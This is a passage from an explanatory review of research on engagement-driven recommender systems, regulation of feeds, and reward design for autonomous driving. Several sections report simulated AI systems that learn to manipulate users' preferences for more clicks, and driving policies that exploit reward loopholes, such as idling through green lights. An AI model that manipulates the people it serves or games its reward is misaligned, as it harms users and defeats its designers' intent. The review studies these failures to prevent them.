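| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

In the simulation, recommendations change users through one rule, loosely based on research in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation. Whenever a left-wing user gets a right-wing article, the simulation multiplies their chance of clicking left-wing articles by a random factor that averages more than 1, up to a maximum chance of 0.75. Right-wing users react to left-wing articles in the same way, and the centrist user never changes.

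Tampering can increase the total number of clicks. Suppose the factor is always 1.1. Thirty left-wing articles would get an average of 12 clicks from the strong-left user. If the system shows seven right-wing articles first, those get an average of only 0.7 clicks, but they raise the chance of clicking a left-wing article to the 0.75 limit. The remaining 23 recommendations, all left-wing, then get an average of 17.25 clicks, for a total of about 18. With only eight recommendations left, showing even one right-wing article would reduce the expected number of clicks.

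The researchers used a simple form of Q-learning because, unlike versions with deep networks, it provably converges on the best policy. They then ran the learned policy 10,000 times with each user. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session on centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed what kind of user it was serving. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing articles, although these users seldom clicked them, and for the rest of the session it mostly showed left-wing ones. With right-wing users, it followed the same pattern with left and right swapped. The centrist, whom the system couldn't polarise, mostly got articles that suited their existing tastes. The policy went through the same three phases with users it hadn't been trained on, including one with a 0.50 chance of clicking left-wing articles and 0.05 for the rest.

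Kasirzadeh and Evans chart the rewards but don't state how much tampering increased them. They compare tampering with a crude policy that recommends the first ten articles at random and then sticks to the source with the best click rate. That policy earned a similar number of clicks, although its random phase would also have polarised some users by accident. The algorithm learned to tamper every time the researchers retrained it, even though tampering had little advantage over this simple policy.

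### Systems that ignore the future

An obvious remedy is to count only immediate rewards, so that the system gains nothing by changing a user's interests. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) found that this doesn't always work. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs caused by its own outputs. In a feed, this can be a change in who uses the service or in what each person is interested in. An incentive to cause such shifts is "hidden" if the learner doesn't act on it, but changes to the training can reveal it.

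Their simplest test is a game in which cooperating loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. A learner with γ = 0 should never cooperate, because it ignores future rewards. A basic policy-based learner almost always passed this test, but Q-learning with γ = 0 cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. The Q-learner tended to repeat its moves, so when it cooperated, it had usually cooperated in the previous round too. It therefore credited the current move with the point earned by the previous one.

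Selection among learners also caused failures. Population-based training runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Every learner in the test gave no weight to future rewards, but those that had cooperated earlier were scoring better, so they were more likely to be copied. Large populations often failed the test.

Krueger and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulated news service. Its recommender only predicted clicks, but showing a topic always increased interest in that topic, and satisfied users visited more often. With population-based training, accuracy improved faster and users' interests drifted further. When compared at the same accuracy, the extra drift appeared only where accuracy was above 60 per cent. The researchers tried moving the learners between copies of the service so that none would benefit from its own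 earlier influence. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news service.

Companies also select among systems. If a team runs long A/B tests and keeps whichever version has the best retention, a version could win partly by changing its users, even if none of its models optimizes for anything beyond the next click. Selection here is much weaker than in the simulation, which copied the best learners every ten steps.

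Users' preferences can also change when the recommender has no incentive to change them. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) tried to remove that incentive from the same simulated news service. Their method scores the recommender as if users' preferences had developed under a baseline, such as random recommendations, regardless of how the recommender actually affected them. This also removes the incentive to keep preferences fixed, so people remain free to change their minds.

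Users' interests then drifted less, with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but they still drifted. In this simulation people always become more interested in what they see, so an accurate recommender deepens the interests they already have. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Removing the incentive is enough only if preferences are "stable", meaning that unintended influence on them is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues say this stability would be hard to prove.

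### Estimating and penalising the shift

Another approach is to predict how a new policy would change people's preferences and penalise the policy for that change. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose doing this before launch. They first train a network on logs of what people saw and chose. Logs don't record preferences, so the network learns to infer preferences that would explain each choice, given an assumed rule for how people choose. The company can then simulate users under a new policy. The network predicts their preferences, the simulation samples a choice and adds it to their history, and the process repeats.

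The method scores the chosen items separately by the user's preferences at that moment, their initial preferences, and the "natural" preferences they would have developed with a random recommender. If a policy has transformed the user's tastes, the items may score well on the first measure and badly on the other two. Penalised training maximises the sum of the three scores.

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users whose tastes drift towards what they expect the feed to offer. Users whose tastes fall in either of two regions choose more predictably, so the recommender can get higher engagement from them.

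| Policy | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Immediate reward, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, reinforcement learning earned 31 per cent more engagement than the policy that counted only immediate reward. It did so by shifting users' tastes towards one region. The items they ended up choosing had about zero value when judged by their initial preferences. The immediate-reward policy shifted tastes in the same direction, but less strongly.

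The penalty kept users much closer to both their initial and natural preferences. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but engagement fell by 30 per cent, to below that of the unpenalised immediate-reward policy. The rise in the sum is unsurprising, since the penalised training maximised it.

These policies were trained on the simulated users themselves, which a company couldn't safely do with real people. The method also worked in a more realistic test, where training used only the network's predictions. Judged by the users' true preferences, the penalised policy scored 15.52 in total and the unpenalised one 3.36. The network's estimates also ranked the two correctly, but they put the unpenalised policy's total at 7.17, more than twice the true figure. A company relying on such estimates could identify the worse policy and still badly underestimate how far it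 would shift people.

### Changed compared with what?

Penalising a recommender for shifting users' tastes requires a baseline, because people's tastes change anyway. Users' initial preferences are a poor baseline on their own, since they make every change look suspect, including changes that come from learning something or growing up. A random recommender roughly approximates having no recommender, but it isn't neutral either. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports a live experiment in which a platform replaced some users' preference profiles with randomly drawn ones, and these users saw less popular posts than the control group did.

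Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that the problem would remain even if designers knew exactly how preferences change. In their example, Bob currently rates seeing a conspiracy theory at −100, but seeing one would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further one at +100. If the system scores each step by Bob's preferences at the time, showing him conspiracy theories loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on each later one, so the total is positive from the third step on. Bob currently wants the system never to show him this material, but once changed he would want to see it every time.

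Most people would side with the first Bob, but nothing in the numbers says so. The same figures could describe someone who hates running until a coach gets them fit. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose preferences count, and each has a flaw. Six of them are:

| What scores the outcome | Problem |
|---|---|
| The user's preferences at each moment | Can reward making the user easier to please |
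| The user's final preferences | Ignores any earlier objections |
| The user's initial preferences | Can block a genuine change of mind |
| The preferences the user would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on them |
| The user's current preferences, one step ahead | Can reward clickbait |
| All the user's possible selves, who must each find the result at least as good as inaction | May leave inaction as the only option |

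Carroll and colleagues prove, for a simple class of problems, that a system scored by the user's preferences at each moment will have an incentive to change the user permanently if doing so leads to higher average reward and the system's planning horizon is long enough. Shortening the horizon doesn't fully solve the problem, because it can leave out the harms of influence, such as the loss of trust that clickbait causes. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept a very cautious system or judge which kinds of influence are acceptable.

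*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a budget for influence, which would limit how far the system could move a person's preferences from a baseline, both in one step and in total over a set period. This would allow some change without anyone having to decide which changes are good. It still requires a baseline, and according to the paper, the appropriate one depends on culture and on the person's stage of development.

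### What the simulations leave open

In all of these simulations, users' preferences change because the researchers wrote rules that change them. Krueger and colleagues say that the shifts in their news service happen "by construction", and Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting where reinforcement learning would act on the incentive to change preferences. The results show that standard algorithms can find and use opportunities to change preferences, but not how often such opportunities exist with real audiences.

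The simulated users are also passive. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who try to keep their opinions from drifting by sometimes ignoring recommendations. It cites surveys in which people report choosing what to consume strategically, and psychological research suggesting that opinions tend to return to a baseline. If many people behave like this, a policy would have to keep influencing them to maintain any change.

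A recommender would also have difficulty learning from real data how to change people. The noise that makes return visits hard to attribute also makes it hard to connect one video with a later change in taste, and the recommender can gain reward much more easily by showing people what they already like. Krueger and colleagues accept that a learner may fail to act on an incentive for either reason.

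Deployed systems also tend to have short horizons, from a single video in OneRec to several days in SlateQ, so slow changes in taste would add little or nothing to their returns. Quick changes could still increase returns, since the tampering in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation took less than one session of 30 articles.

### What a live test would have to measure

Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence recommenders have on users' preferences in practice. One reason this is hard is that when people watch more of something after months on a feed, their tastes may have changed, or the feed may simply be showing them more of it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment in which a content moderation campaign, meant to promote social good, made a short-video platform more engaging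 even after the campaign ended. The evidence suggests that the recommender learned from the behaviour the campaign had prompted and changed people's feeds.

A convincing test would randomly assign each person to a baseline feed or to one of two recommenders with the same reward and inputs but different horizons. To separate changes in people from changes in feeds, the platform could show every group the same selection of items before and after the test, and ask everyone the same survey questions. The test would need to run for months. It would also need to track people who left, because a feed that drove moderates away would otherwise seem to have made its users more extreme.

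If tastes changed more under the longer horizon, the platform would still have to find out whether the policy had learned to cause the change. One sign would be recommendations that people rarely click at first but that lead to more clicks later, as in the second phase of the political simulation. The platform could also retrain the policy on simulated users with fixed preferences and check whether its recommendations differ, which would approximate Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition.

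Researchers would also have to ask users whether they welcomed the change, ideally both before and after it, though the two answers might conflict, as Bob's do. Kasirzadeh and Evans note that experiments on real users would raise ethical questions. But platforms already run some of these comparisons for commercial reasons. SlateQ's live test was one, though it did not measure whether viewers' tastes had changed.

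## How engagement ranking affects people

Several research teams have tested engagement-ranked feeds on real users. Most of their evidence concerns the effects of ranking for engagement, regardless of the algorithm used. Two of the main studies, for example, examined Twitter's 2023 ranking, which relied on supervised predictions rather than reinforcement learning. A change in people's opinions under such a feed therefore doesn't mean that the system learned to change them, the way the simulated recommenders did.

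### What people got and what they wanted

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the tweets Twitter's ranking picked with the tweets users said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed together and answered questions about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

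The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely the answers vary). By a common convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | not asked | +0.24 |
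| Reader's feelings about the other side | not asked | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | not asked | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the service with the ranked timeline. In the survey by Milli and colleagues, readers slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but they did not prefer the ranked political tweets. With the ranked tweets, readers felt more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness, the four emotions in the survey. Milli and colleagues had expected them to feel happier and less angry, reasoning that platforms keep the rankings that bring people back.

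The team then built a third timeline from the ten tweets that each person said they most wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents was about the same. Giving people what they ask for could shelter them from disagreement. A variant that broke ties between equally wanted tweets by favouring the less hostile ones mostly avoided this problem. Both versions could choose from only about twenty tweets per person, and a platform would have far more civil posts from the other side to draw on.

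The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users overall. They also had to consider each tweet in turn, including some they would normally have scrolled past.

### Turning the algorithm off, and on

The largest early experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, with the cooperation of their owner, Meta. In one of them, which included about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users (Princeton SPIA, 2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some users a feed with the newest posts first. Their paper, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), reports that these users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Engagement ranking is therefore not worse than a chronological feed in every respect.

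Three months of this had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. A companion experiment removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. According to Scimex, a science news service, that cut content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6 per cent. But participants knew less about the news afterwards, and their polarisation did not change significantly.

Many people took these results to mean that feed algorithms have little political influence. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested whether the influence instead comes early and then persists. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users of X to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, chosen at random. About a quarter had used the chronological feed beforehand, so the team could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on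 as well as off. The effects are again in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Switched on | Switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and dislike of the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |

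The first four effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching it off are. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 11.7 per cent of those moved to the algorithm followed a conservative account at the end of the experiment, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who stayed. Someone who turns the algorithm off after years of use still follows the accounts it led them to. The *chronological* feeds of people the team had moved to the algorithm contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had not been moved.

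This would explain why the Meta experiment found no effect, although Gauthier and colleagues tested the explanation only on X. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from the rest in ways the survey did not measure. Reweighting the sample by age, education and other recorded traits did not remove the asymmetry.

Ranking by engagement may not explain the direction of the shift. X's algorithm raised the share of conservative posts from 14.6 to 17.1 per cent and of liberal posts from 32.0 to 33.0 per cent, and it cut posts by news organisations by more than half. The posts it promoted had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, as expected from ranking by engagement. But Gauthier and colleagues note that such effects can also depend on what a platform's owner prefers. Earlier research had found a tilt towards right-wing content on Twitter well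 before Elon Musk bought it.

### Moving the hostile posts

Switching a whole algorithm changes many things at once, but Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only one kind of content in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. (Science published the work in 2025 under a different title.) Their browser extension sent each participant's X feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship. A post with at least four of these features counted as hostile, and about one post in ten did.

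The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with no changes in the first three. One test, with 727 participants, moved hostile posts far down the feed, and another, with 529, added more of them. Each test had its own control group. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

Demoting hostile posts cut exposure to them by 91 per cent and warmed feelings by 2.1 degrees (95 per cent confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Adding them increased exposure by 23 per cent and cooled feelings by 2.5 degrees. The true warming effect could be tiny, since its interval nearly reaches zero, but the two tests moved feelings in opposite directions, as predicted. In surveys inside the feed, people also reported about 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale when hostile posts were demoted. The survey after the experiment detected no change in emotions.

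The team also detected no change in likes, reposts or time spent on X. That is encouraging for a company worried about losing engagement, but the test was far too small to rule out a loss. Pinterest adopts changes that make a difference of a tenth of a per cent, and a test with 1,256 people could not detect a loss that small.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and longer test. The researchers held a competition for alternative rankings, chose three entries and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, their browser extension altered the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of desktop users. The analysis covers 9,386 people, including 2,729 in a control group with ordinary feeds. One ranking promoted posts showing compassion or reasoning and demoted insults and moral outrage. Another inserted news from 95 credible sources across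 the political spectrum.

Taken together, the five rankings narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by 1.5 degrees, about as much as it grows in two and a half years, on average, in the United States. The gap narrowed partly because people cooled towards their own side. The researchers found no significant effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for opponents or support for partisan violence.

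Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. X ranked posts by a weighted sum of many predicted actions, which is only loosely related to minutes spent on a desktop. If its ranking had already been maximising time on the site, a ranking with a different purpose should have reduced that time.

People in the treated groups also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (−0.04 standard deviations). Most of the decline came from two rankings, one that added news and one that showed posts challenging political stereotypes. Both replaced some posts people would otherwise have seen with posts from accounts they didn't follow. Stray and colleagues suggest that this may have removed posts that users valued.

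### The claim about YouTube

The New York Times' *The Making of a YouTube Radical* (June 2019) told the story of Caleb Cain, a young man from West Virginia who had spent years watching far-right videos. The article linked experiences like his to YouTube's recommendations and mentioned Reinforce, the reinforcement learning system that Chen and colleagues had just described. The reporter, Kevin Roose, explained in WRAL TechWire's *Unraveling YouTube's 'rabbit hole' recommendation algorithm* (2019) that he began investigating YouTube because online extremists kept naming it when he asked how they had become radicalised.

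Interviews with extremists are a good way to find a possible cause, but they leave out everyone who watched the same recommendations and did not become an extremist. Cain's case is also a poor example of the reinforcement learner's effects. By his own account, he discovered the far right nearly five years before the article appeared, which was long before YouTube tested that system.

Researchers have since audited YouTube with sock puppets, automated accounts that imitate viewers. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues used 100,000 of them for *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023). YouTube recommended videos that matched each account's politics, and for right-leaning accounts the match grew closer as the account followed more recommendations. The videos did not become meaningfully more extreme in ideology, but a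 growing proportion came from extremist, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic channels, most of all for right-leaning accounts. People who cite the audit for or against the "rabbit hole" tend to mention only one of these last two findings.

Sock puppets click as programmed, so they cannot show what people would choose. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on real viewers. Browsing records show that many views of radical videos come from other websites rather than YouTube's recommendations, and that people who watch extreme channels tend to subscribe to them already. Recommendations may still have led those people to subscribe, as they led users to follow accounts on X.

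Liu and colleagues also ran four experiments with 8,883 participants on a copy of YouTube's interface. In three of them, people began with a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more, each from four recommendations. For some people, three of the four recommendations shared the last video's point of view, while for others the split was even. The slanted recommendations changed what people watched and how long they stayed, but had no detectable polarising effect on their opinions. The fourth experiment compared sequences of increasingly extreme videos with sequences that stayed at one level, and there was again little polarising effect.

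Each session lasted 15 to 30 minutes. Liu and colleagues stress that they cannot rule out effects from years of viewing or on a small, susceptible group, and Cain's story involves both. YouTube also changed its recommendations in 2019, so later audits describe a different system. The experiments partly address this by using a stronger slant than YouTube's own.

The evidence therefore counts against the idea that YouTube's recommendations quickly radicalise large numbers of viewers. It has little bearing on the narrower claim about reinforcement learning, because these studies examined YouTube's recommendations as a whole and did not compare viewers' opinions with and without Reinforce.

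### Which preferences count

Economists have traditionally trusted what people do over what they say, because survey answers often predict behaviour badly. Someone who tells a researcher that they want less political anger may be describing the person they would like to be. On this view, the extra time people spent on Twitter's ranked timeline is better evidence of what they want than their survey answers are. The opposing view is that pausing over a shocking post is closer to a reflex than a choice.

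In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan modelled a platform whose users have inconsistent preferences. Each user has an impulsive self, which takes the next item if it is tempting enough, and a considered self, which makes the remaining decisions, including whether to use the platform at all. The platform's goal is to make users happy, but it can observe only their behaviour.

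A simplified model with invented numbers shows how engagement ranking can go wrong. On reflection, a user values the first video of a session at 5 and each further video at −1, because the time would be better spent elsewhere. After each video, the user impulsively watches another with probability p, so a session averages 1/(1 − p) videos.

| p | Average videos per session | Value to the considered self |
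|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 6.7 | −0.7 |

As the videos become more tempting, viewing rises and the value of a session falls. The value becomes negative somewhere above p = 0.83, and the considered self then deletes the app, so viewing drops from about six videos a session to none. Until then, every engagement figure has improved, and a retention measure would not have predicted the deletion either.

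In the model, people may watch for longer and be better off if the platform finds videos that the considered self values more. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the viewing data look alike whether longer viewing helps people or harms them, so a platform needs other evidence to tell the two cases apart.

Survey answers are an obvious way to measure people's considered preferences, and using them need not conflict with a company's interests. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms, who agreed that using survey answers about individual posts in ranking can improve retention. But considered preferences aren't always more generous toward other groups. Research on Facebook found that ranking by stated preferences reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group, whereas on Twitter it increased the dominance of their own political side.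 People may endorse their dislike of political opponents on reflection.

The gap between the two kinds of preference also seems to depend on the content. On Twitter, they conflicted over politics but roughly agreed on other topics. This is a stronger reason to correct engagement ranking where surveys show a conflict than to discard it.

### What the law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) does not forbid ranking by engagement, but Article 27 requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling (Article 38), assess the systemic risks that their design creates (Article 34), and take reasonable, proportionate and effective steps to reduce those risks (Article 35).

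The experiment on X gives some reason to doubt that an optional feed has much effect by itself. Three-quarters of participants had been using the default algorithmic feed, and switching it off did not change their opinions or the accounts they followed.

The European Commission, which enforces these duties on the largest platforms, has begun to challenge the default. Its press release of 6 February, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the "highly personalised recommender system" among TikTok's addictive features. The law firm Schjødt, in *Addictive platform design under DSA scrutiny*, reads the finding as a demand to redesign core features instead of adding optional controls. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive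 Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). In July the Commission made similar preliminary findings against Meta, according to Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026).

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok's ranking itself. According to its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with one type of video, the more of it the feed recommends, even when the videos concern sadness, isolation or body image. Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that, in the Commission's preliminary view, TikTok failed in its duties both to assess this risk adequately and to do enough to reduce it.

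The political experiments provide little evidence about such harm. Neither Gauthier and colleagues nor Stray and colleagues found significant effects on well-being, but they studied American adults on other platforms, whereas the Commission is particularly concerned about minors and vulnerable adults.

A preliminary finding is an accusation that the company can answer. If the Commission confirms it, it can fine the company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, according to IT-Online. The November finding was the fifth against TikTok, and none had yet had far-reaching consequences for the company, according to Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) ("EU Commission discovers the rabbit hole at TikTok").

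The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that a platform's feed is constitutionally protected speech when the platform compiles it according to its own content standards. The court expressly left open whether the same is true of algorithms that respond solely to how users act online, which would include a pure engagement ranker.

A platform can also be liable for its own speech. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, generally protects platforms from lawsuits over what their users post. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's recommendation of a "blackout challenge" video to a ten-year-old girl, who died after attempting it. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), another appeals court held that the law did protect Facebook's ranking of extremist material.

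State legislatures have focused on children. In 2024 California and New York passed laws against giving minors "addictive feeds" without a parent's consent. Broadly, these are feeds that select posts using data about the user, so a chronological feed of accounts the user follows remains legal. The laws restrict the data used to rank posts but not what the ranking is designed to maximize. A federal appeals court let most of California's law stand in September 2025, while the industry's challenge to it continued.

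Juries have also started to consider platform design. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who had used their services since childhood. Her lawyers based their argument on features such as endless scrolling and autoplay rather than on particular posts.

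## Reward functions for driving

Recommenders can take their reward from people's responses, such as clicks. Driving has no equivalent signal, so engineers who want to train a driving policy have to write a formula that scores what the car does. The formula must weigh progress against collisions, traffic law, the passengers' comfort and the convenience of other road users, and these often conflict. For example, a car waiting to turn across oncoming traffic can save time for itself and the drivers behind it by taking a small gap, but a crash is then more likely than if it waits for a larger one.

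Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, tried to define three of these terms and found problems with each. For progress, they considered rewarding each fraction of the route covered. A taxi that always stops halfway would then receive the same reward as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, though they would much prefer the second. Breaking the law can lead to a fine, an hour at the roadside or a prison sentence, and there is no obvious way to weigh these against each other. Comfort is hard to observe, because a driver who brakes late but safely can frighten passengers without affecting the outcome of the trip. Passengers' ratings are biased and asking for them after every ride is a nuisance, so the researchers consider measuring retention instead. Retention would be as hard to attribute to particular rides as it is to particular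 recommendations in a feed.

### Adding up the terms

Most driving rewards are weighted sums, like the scores that rank posts in a feed. *Dreaming Across Towns* offers a recent example from CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator. These are the main terms in *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026):

| What happens in a step | Reward |
|---|---|
| Progress along the route | +50 × progress |
| Distance d from the middle of the route | −10 × d², with d capped at 1.5 |
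| Heading error e | −50 × e², with e capped at 0.5 |
| Speed above or below 5 | −1 × the difference |
| Driving in the wrong lane, or off the road | −20 each |
| Collision | −500 |
| Reaching the goal | +200 |

Progress, collisions and arrival are outcomes that a passenger would care about. The terms for position, heading and speed describe how the designers expect a good driver to get there. They give the learner something to improve at every step, long before it first reaches a goal, but they also have side effects. A stationary car loses at least 5 per step, so 100 steps of waiting would cost as much as a collision, whatever the car was waiting for. (In practice the episode may end sooner, because persistent low speed terminates it.)

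Researchers call adding such hints reward shaping. The learner receives the true reward plus a shaping reward. If the designers choose the shaping reward badly, the policy with the highest total reward may no longer be the one that drives best.

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) report in *CaRL* that when they retrained Roach, an earlier CARLA system, some policies learned to sit through green lights. Roach rewards the car for matching a speed that hand-written rules recommend. At a red light that speed is zero, so a waiting car collects the full speed reward at every step. CARLA's lights stay red for a long time and turn green only briefly, so a car that sat through the green could soon collect this reward again. In many training runs this habit eventually disappeared, but the finished policies still slowed down on the way to a green light, presumably to catch the next red one.

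Designers can add hints without changing which policy is best. In a method that Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published in 1999, each situation s has a potential Φ(s), such as minus the distance left to the goal. The shaping reward for moving from s to s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode, the discounted shaping rewards cancel out except for the first and last potentials. If the designers set the potential at the end of every episode to zero, the rewards add up to −Φ(start), whatever the car does in between. A car driving in circles would gain reward while approaching the goal and lose it while moving away. If the designers rewarded the approach without penalizing the retreat, the car could accumulate reward by circling.

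### Nineteen published rewards

Knox and colleagues wanted to know how common bad reward design was. They collected 19 papers published between 2017 and 2020, including every paper they could find on reinforcement learning for driving from the leading robotics and machine learning venues, and some from respected venues for autonomous driving. They chose ten arbitrarily for close study and wrote to the researchers for missing details. They then applied eight checks. Failing any of the first five indicates a fault in the reward, while failing any of the last three is a warning.

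| Check | Sign of trouble | How many failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | The reward includes hints about how to drive, with no guarantee that they are harmless | 13 of 19, and arguably 2 more |
| 2. Preference order | Crashing halfway earns more than staying parked | 7 of 9 |
| 3. Risk tolerance | The reward favours driving even at crash rates people would not accept | 9 of 9 |
| 4. Loopholes | A trained policy gains reward through bad driving | No catastrophic cases, one subtle one |
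| 5. Missing attributes | The reward ignores something that matters | 10 of 10 |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same outcome | No count given |
| 7. Trial and error | Designers adjusted the reward until the policy looked right | 8 of 8 who described their process |
| 8. Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the problem's definition | 9 of 10 |

Eight of the closely studied papers used shaping. Their shaping terms included penalties for changing lanes, steering away from straight ahead and leaving the centre of the lane. Each penalty is reasonable on an ordinary stretch of road, but the one for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving over to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room. None of the eight papers separated the shaping terms from the true reward or discussed a guarantee like the one from 1999.

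For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with one that never leaves its parking space. Anybody would prefer the parked car. The researchers could estimate the return for both cars under nine of the ten reward functions, because collisions seemed impossible in the remaining task.

Under the flawed reward function published with CARLA in 2017, a policy that crashed halfway through every trip would outscore one that never drove. In Knox and colleagues' reconstruction, the car earns 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of added speed. It loses up to 2 points for overlapping the pavement, up to 2 for overlapping the other lane, and 0.00002 for total collision damage. The damage penalty cancels the reward for only a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. On a one-kilometre route, a completed trip earns 1,003 points, a crash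 halfway earns 501 and staying parked earns 0. The learner still has a reason to avoid crashing, because a crash ends the trip and forfeits the points for the remaining 500 metres.

### How many crashes a reward accepts

Two of the nine reward functions rank staying parked above crashing. The third check measures how often a policy could crash before these two functions would rank it below staying parked.

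Suppose a completed 10 km trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −90. If a fraction p of trips succeed, driving and parking have the same expected return when

10p − 90(1 − p) = 0

which gives p = 0.9. With nine successful trips for every crash, the reward favours driving as long as the car crashes less than about once every 100 km. Knox and colleagues assume that the crash comes halfway through its trip, which makes the exact figure 95 km.

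The more cautious of the two real rewards was used to train LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds. It subtracts 1 point per second and 0.1 whenever the car accelerates or brakes. A collision at v metres per second subtracts 1,000 × (v² + 0.5), or about 2,326 at the system's average speed. On a 40-metre route, a successful trip has a return of −31 and a crash about −2,342. (The paper's appendix prints −515.71 for the crash, but its final result follows from −2,342.) The parked car gets −120 because it loses a point every second until a two-minute limit. Driving and staying parked have the same average return when the probability of a successful trip is p = 0.962, which means about 25 successful trips per crash, or one crash every 1.02 km. For the other reward, which is for crossing junctions, the equivalent rate is one crash every 0.11 km.

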